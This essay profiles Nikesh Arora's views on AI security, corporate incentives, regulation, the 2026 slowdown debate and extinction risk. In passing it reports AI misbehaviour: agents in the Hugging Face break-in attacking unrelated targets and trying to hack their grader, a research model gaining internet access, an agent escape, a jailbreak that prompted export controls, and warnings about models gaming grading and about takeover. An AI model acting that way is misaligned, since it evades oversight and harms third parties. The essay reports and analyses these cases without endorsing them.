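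That last step is doubtful. Minutes later on the same call, he praised an arrangement in which OpenAI gives four outside companies early access to its models so they can study the models' behavior. Those companies didn't train the models either. Also, a team that trains both the agent and its supervisor may well build the same blind spot into both.

Arora's advice to bring security in before deployment comes from the January 2026 episode of *Threat Vector*, the Palo Alto Networks podcast. He had spoken that morning to a chief information officer who was deploying AI and hadn't once worried about whether it was secure. When the officer said his team was "jerry-rigging some things", Arora replied that jerry-rigging, production and security don't go together. He was fairly forgiving, because nobody secures something before knowing whether it works, and he called security by design an aspiration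 that companies don't quite meet. He then described his own company's role as turning up with "something that can secure what you just built", which means adding security afterwards, as most customers probably will.

### What he asks of boards

Arora gives security staff specific instructions, but he mostly tells boards to act urgently. On Palo Alto Networks' *Frontier AI Defense* page, which advertises the testing service, he calls on every security leader, board and AI company to treat the matter "with the urgency it demands". The company's predictions for 2026 included a wave of personal liability for executives whose AI goes wrong, which is likely to get directors' attention.

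Arora wants top management to find money and set a deadline. He said in November that companies were paying for AI testing out of emergency funds, and he expected security budgets to rise over the next two years. According to Sequoia Capital's summary of his podcast interview, security chiefs are risk managers, and established companies must move quickly because start-ups tolerate more risk. If so, a board has to decide how much risk to accept, but Arora offers little help with that. Directors could start by asking how long the company takes to notice an intruder and which of its AI agents can reach customers' data.

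There are few written records of his talks at Ignite, and at his company's other events the advice comes alongside product launches. *Palo Alto Networks at Hello Tomorrow*, a summary of the April 2025 event, lists real-time detection among the themes, along with a new platform for building security agents and a plan to buy Protect AI. At the March 2026 event, *Tomorrow, Secured*, his session appeared alongside the launches of a browser for small businesses and a new version of Prisma AIRS, which controls AI applications.

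### What he stands to gain

Early in 2026, investors feared that AI would replace security companies. "We were all guilty and convicted of near death," Arora said of that fear in September. By the end of March he had bought $10 million of his company's shares, 24/7 Wall St. reported. The shares were down for the year until 7 April, when the company began testing Mythos. By 1 September they had risen 113% since then, according to 金融界.

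Arora is open about the commercial benefit to his industry. He told Garfinkle that Mythos and its rivals had created "the best marketing moment for the cybersecurity industry in history", and he told analysts that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had got chief executives interested in cybersecurity, which Arora had failed to do in eight years. He also expected major breaches in the coming years at companies that modernise too slowly, and said this would generally be "a tailwind for all of us in this space". On *Threat Vector* he had talked of raising his company's value from about $150 billion to $500 billion.

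His business interest now extends beyond security. On 18 November Palo Alto Networks announced it would buy Applied Compute for $4.5 billion in shares. Applied Compute trains open-weight models, which companies can download, adapt to their own data and run wherever they like. Alspach reports that the deal should close by the end of April 2027. Arora said the new business could "dwarf" what the company earns from cybersecurity. He would then sell companies both AI models and the protection he says those models need. He expects security to cost customers 3% to 5% of what they spend on running AI, so he gains when they use more AI.

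On the call in the Forecaster transcript, Citigroup analyst Fatima Boolani asked whether this would make the company lose its position as a neutral "Switzerland" among AI suppliers. Arora answered that before building a Switzerland product, a company should make sure its "Apple product" works, meaning one where a single vendor controls every part. He doesn't seem to think neutrality matters much at this stage, though a customer who wants an outside opinion on its AI might disagree.

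Arora can have a commercial interest in his advice and still be right. His company sees attacks on tens of thousands of networks, so he may know more about attackers than his customers do, and the company would suffer if customers who took his advice kept getting breached. His interest matters most when following the advice requires a purchase. A company can restrict its agents' permissions, or involve its security staff in an AI project from the first day, without paying him anything. But to follow his advice on consolidation, it has to buy a platform from some vendor, and he was already urging customers to do that in February 2024, two years before Mythos. In September 2026 he described three separate upheavals that year (the arrival of autonomous agents, Mythos and the spread of open-weight models) and said all three led to "a single conclusion", that companies need unified, real-time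 defence.

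## What does he think governments can do, and how great does he think the danger is?

Arora thinks AI is moving too fast for governments, but he doesn't want anyone to slow it down. He would rather have companies hold back products they don't trust. He considers the risk that AI will wipe out humanity "extremely small". He has said far less about policy than about security, and most of his policy comments come from a speech in February 2026 and an interview that September.

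### Slow institutions

At the India AI Impact Summit, Arora said he had never seen a technology move so fast. The Tribune's *Trust, governance, security are key challenges in AI era* (2026) reports him saying that AI was accelerating "faster than our institutions and governance framework" and that the gap could become "a tangible threat". He named three challenges: governance and accountability, the effect on people's jobs, and the security of the data AI systems use.

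He was fairly reassuring about jobs. He said replacing even one job with an agent takes a long time, because people won't trust agents quickly. If so, institutions have more time to prepare for unemployment than for cyberattacks, since attackers can use a new model without waiting for anyone to trust it.

The Tribune doesn't report Arora proposing a law or a regulator. Speeding up the institutions or slowing down AI would narrow the gap he described, and in February he left both options open. Anthropic's Dario Amodei made much the same complaint in June. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. But Amodei went on to argue for binding rules on testing models.

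At an investor conference held by the bank UBS, Palo Alto Networks called for regulation that focuses on outcomes instead of prescribing procedures, according to Quartr's *UBS Global Technology and AI Conference summary* (2026). The summary doesn't name the speaker, who may not have been Arora. A procedural rule might require a hospital to buy only certified security products, while an outcome rule might require it to detect intrusions within an hour and let it decide how. The company has a commercial reason to prefer outcome rules, because it also complained that certifying products for the federal government takes too long.

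Outcome rules suit a risk like slow detection, which regulators can measure and companies can correct. They are much less useful against a one-time disaster, because by the time a regulator can observe the outcome, it is too late to enforce the rule. Anyone who takes such disasters seriously will want to regulate procedures by inspecting how developers train and test their models.

In a post on X after his November meeting with Modi, Arora wrote that the prime minister was keen to understand how AI could spread safely and "what dangers it poses in the hands of bad actors", according to Free Press Journal's *'Amazed By His Grasp Of Technology'* (2026). He offered his company's help in the post but recommended no policy. The mention of bad actors is typical of Arora, who mostly worries about people misusing AI. The people he argued with in September also worry about AI doing harm without being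 told to.

### The call for a slowdown

In early September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, left the industry and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) asked developers to improve their models more slowly.

His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. He feared this progress could outrun people's ability to understand and control the systems. His second was his alarm at the Hugging Face break-in, in which OpenAI's agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program grading them. Amodei worried that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm of agents that behaved no better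 could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

He wanted every leading developer to give outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has, so that they could check its safety practices, and he immediately committed Anthropic to this. Companies in democratic countries would then agree, with their governments' support, on safety standards and limits on the pace of development, though he was not asking for a halt. The democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

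Amodei also explained why he had thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023. He said models were then too weak to deceive anyone or attack anything, so studying their dangers was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models give researchers plenty to study. He believes that even an extra year or two, if researchers used it well, could greatly reduce the risk.

Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed the same day and promised evaluators similar access. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", though Berkowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* that Anthropic is a major customer of Musk's data centres. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft also backed the idea, while Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia had already disagreed, according to Parekh (2026) in *'All Together Now' in AI*.

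Arora first responded on X by calling the appeal a "NINJA MOVE". Constantin reports that he later told CNBC he thought the AI companies wanted sympathy from regulators and a free pass on liability for harm their models cause.

Others suspected the companies' motives too. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya said Amodei was making a case for concentrating power in Anthropic, according to Berkowitz. The commentator Dave Karpf noted that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to go public. But Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, reached a very different conclusion from Arora's. He argued that companies racing for customers and investors' money produce the worst outcomes and that regulation can change what they find profitable, so he didn't want to leave slowing the race to them.

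Arora offered no evidence for his suspicion about liability, and the published proposals give it little support. After the essay, Sarah Heck, Anthropic's policy chief, called for a national law that would require tests of frontier models and let the government block unsafe ones, which would add to developers' duties. Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. He was probably thinking of competition law, which can stop rivals from agreeing to hold back their products, but permission to cooperate would not protect them from lawsuits. Still, the suspicion isn't absurd, because a company that had passed an official test could later cite it in court as a sign that it had been careful.

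### "Not everybody is going to pace themselves"

Arora gave CNBC his main argument on 22 September, the day he also appeared at HumanX. By then he was talking less about the companies' motives and more about whether a slowdown could work. It was "unrealistic", he said, because "not everybody is going to pace themselves". Stenlund (2026), in *Palo Alto-chefen*, a Swedish account of the interview, adds that he saw no easy way to design a system that decides how fast AI may develop. Put together, the argument runs roughly like this:

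1. Companies and research groups around the world are developing AI at the same time.
2. Some of them will try to get ahead whatever the others agree.
3. The leading labs are the most responsible developers.
4. If the leading labs slowed down, less responsible developers would catch up or overtake them.
5. It is therefore better to leave the pace alone and have each company hold back any product it doesn't trust to be safe.

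Arora implied the claim about less responsible developers catching up rather than stating it, but the conclusion doesn't follow without it.

This is a strong objection to voluntary restraint. Suppose two developers each choose whether to slow down or race. Each gets 4 points for racing alone, 3 if both slow down, 2 if both race and 1 for slowing down alone. Racing is better for each developer whatever the other does, because it gets 4 instead of 3 if the other slows down, and 2 instead of 1 if the other races. So both race and get 2, although both would prefer the 3 they would get by slowing down together.

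If a law takes 2 points from anyone who races, racing alone is worth 2 and racing together nothing, so each developer does better by slowing down. The law is useful because companies won't pace themselves. So Arora's remark fails as an objection to binding rules, at least where the law applies to everyone in the race. If one developer is in a country that ignores the law, it goes on racing, and the company that obeys gets 1 point instead of 2. His argument is therefore much stronger against a national law than against an international one.

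Anthropic's own behavior supports Arora's view that little can be expected from voluntary action, and Amodei's view that a law is needed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on 30 November, Amodei proposed five elements for a law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the whole frontier. Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait before using a new model to help build the next one. According to Parekh's *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (2026), Anthropic adopted a voluntary wait of 14 days, while Amodei proposed 60 to 90 days for the law. So the company that argues hardest for a slowdown would wait four to six times as long if its rivals had to wait too.

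Anthropic also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Its shares rose about 8% in early trading that day, so investors evidently didn't think the delay would cost it much. Amodei himself called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. He and Arora agree on more than their September quarrel suggests, but they differ over whether developers and governments can do anything between stopping AI and leaving it unrestricted.

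OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access, the company reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Arora called a slowdown unrealistic two days into that pause. OpenAI had already paused some training for two weeks that summer, according to *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei defends his approach to regulation* (2026), a Fortune newsletter. A leading lab can therefore stop for a short time without ruining itself. But OpenAI stopped for less than two weeks to deal with its own security failures. It did not agree to move more slowly for years, so Arora's doubt about a longer slowdown stands.

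His alternative, asking each company to withhold products it doesn't trust, is harder to defend because it also relies on voluntary restraint. A developer reckless enough to ignore a slowdown will presumably release an unsafe model too. The leading labs may do better. Berkowitz reports that in August OpenAI said it would slow development of Astra, then its newest model, because of cybersecurity concerns. But this year's break-ins by AI models happened during tests, so withholding the models from customers would not have prevented them.

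Arora gave no evidence that the leading labs are the most responsible developers. He could well be right, since a careless lab can still be more careful than its competitors. But in the same month, he blamed an AI lab for an agent's escape.

### The export controls of June 2026

The US government had already stopped a frontier model that summer. On 12 June, the Trump administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's new models Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fable 5 is a related model with extra guardrails for the general public. According to Masnick, who writes for the technology blog Techdirt, the administration acted because of a jailbreak, a way of getting a model past its safeguards, after Amazon, one of Anthropic's biggest investors, alerted it.

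Export controls normally restrict what a company sends abroad, but Anthropic had to disable the models for everyone, presumably because it's hard to tell an online service's foreign users from its American ones. Garfinkle reports that the government later let the company restore Mythos to a small number of vetted American users, and then to selected users in 15 other countries. According to Parekh, Anthropic's best models were off the market for twenty days, and the government then restricted access to OpenAI's too.

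A government can therefore take a model away from its users almost overnight, which is faster than Arora's February remarks about slow institutions would suggest. The episode is weaker evidence that governments can slow AI development, because the controls restricted who could use the models and left Anthropic free to train better ones. Washington was also dealing with American companies, which have to obey it.

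Arora's view of the controls is hard to establish. Garfinkle's profile of him describes them but doesn't quote him on them. His 20VC interview, which covered government intervention, came out while the controls were in force. In 许's Chinese translation, he said Mythos would eventually speed up cybersecurity, but that is a view about the model rather than the controls. His company was an early tester of Mythos, so rules that admit only vetted users would probably hurt it less than most companies.

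### Agreement with China

The best argument for Arora's scepticism is that a foreign developer could ignore American law, so China matters a great deal. He told CNBC he doubted that the United States and China could agree on AI safety soon, because American politicians and executives don't yet agree among themselves on what they want. According to Stenlund, Arora thinks the United States has to settle its own goals and rules first.

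Arora had good reason to say that Americans disagree. While the heads of several AI companies asked for restraint, President Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerated concerns, according to The Times of Israel. Masnick observed that investors who had accused the Biden administration of wanting to shut down powerful models cheered when Trump's administration shut them down. The White House later moved somewhat closer to the companies' position. Amodei writes in his second essay that its Accord on Super Intelligence advocated steps similar to the embedded evaluators he had proposed.

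But countries can make a limited agreement before they settle every argument at home. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, in the middle of an arms race, because neither wanted a war to start by accident. Stenlund reports that the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the United States and China had discussed a dialogue on AI and a system for reporting serious incidents that affect national security. Amodei credits the White House with steps to establish an incident hotline with China during a state visit in September.

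These steps count against Arora's doubt if he meant that the two governments would agree on nothing, but the hotline barely affects it if he meant that they wouldn't agree to slow down. A government can report an incident after something has gone wrong without giving up any advantage, but before limiting its pace it has to believe that the other side is not secretly training a better model. Amodei accepts that this is hard to verify and wants coordination only "to the extent this is possible". Anthropic also wants the United States to keep its most advanced chips from China, which would make a Chinese developer less able to overtake companies that slow down. Those restrictions directly answer Arora's argument, though they may also make China less willing to cooperate.

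### The risk of extinction

CNBC also asked Arora about an Anthropic researcher's estimate that AI has a 10% chance of wiping out humanity. He called this "highly unlikely", Constantin reports, and said the real probability was "extremely small". He gave no number and did not explain how he reached this view.

The researcher was probably Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, which studies how to make models do what people intend. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026) reports that in September he gave a personal estimate of more than 10% for the risk of extinction within a decade, but judged current models to be low-risk. A 10% risk over a decade would be about 1% a year if the risk were the same every year.

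In November Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* (2026). He didn't give a percentage either, and people could survive a takeover, so his warning isn't directly comparable to Hubinger's estimate. Christiano explained that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading. The agents that broke into Hugging Face and tried to hack their grader are a small but real example. That falls far short of human extinction, and nobody has a record of past cases from which to calculate the odds.

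Huang rejected the extinction warnings more forcefully than Arora. He called them irresponsible and unscientific, according to CBS News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"* (2026). Science can't yet support either a figure like 10% or the claim that the risk is "extremely small".

Christiano and Hubinger have spent years studying how AI systems behave, whereas Arora relies on his engineers, who are experts in attacks on computer networks. This is a reason to give the researchers' opinions more weight, although people who already fear AI are more likely to choose that work. Arora may have a commercial reason to play down the risk, since he sells AI products. But he loses nothing by frightening people about cyberattacks, so one can't dismiss him as someone who always finds AI harmless.

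Arora's estimate, "extremely small", is also too vague to base policy on. In a world of eight billion people, the expected number of deaths would be eight if he meant one chance in a billion, but eight million if he meant one in a thousand, which would be enough to justify a good deal of regulation.

He and the researchers may be estimating different things. In the same answer, Arora said "it's our job to make sure we build in the guardrails", so his small probability may assume that companies do that job. Amodei similarly argues in his November essay that people can make the risks very small if they make the right choices, and he rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. They disagree about how likely companies are to make those choices in time without a law or a slower pace. Arora has less reason than most to assume they will, since he said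 in February that AI was outrunning the institutions that govern it.
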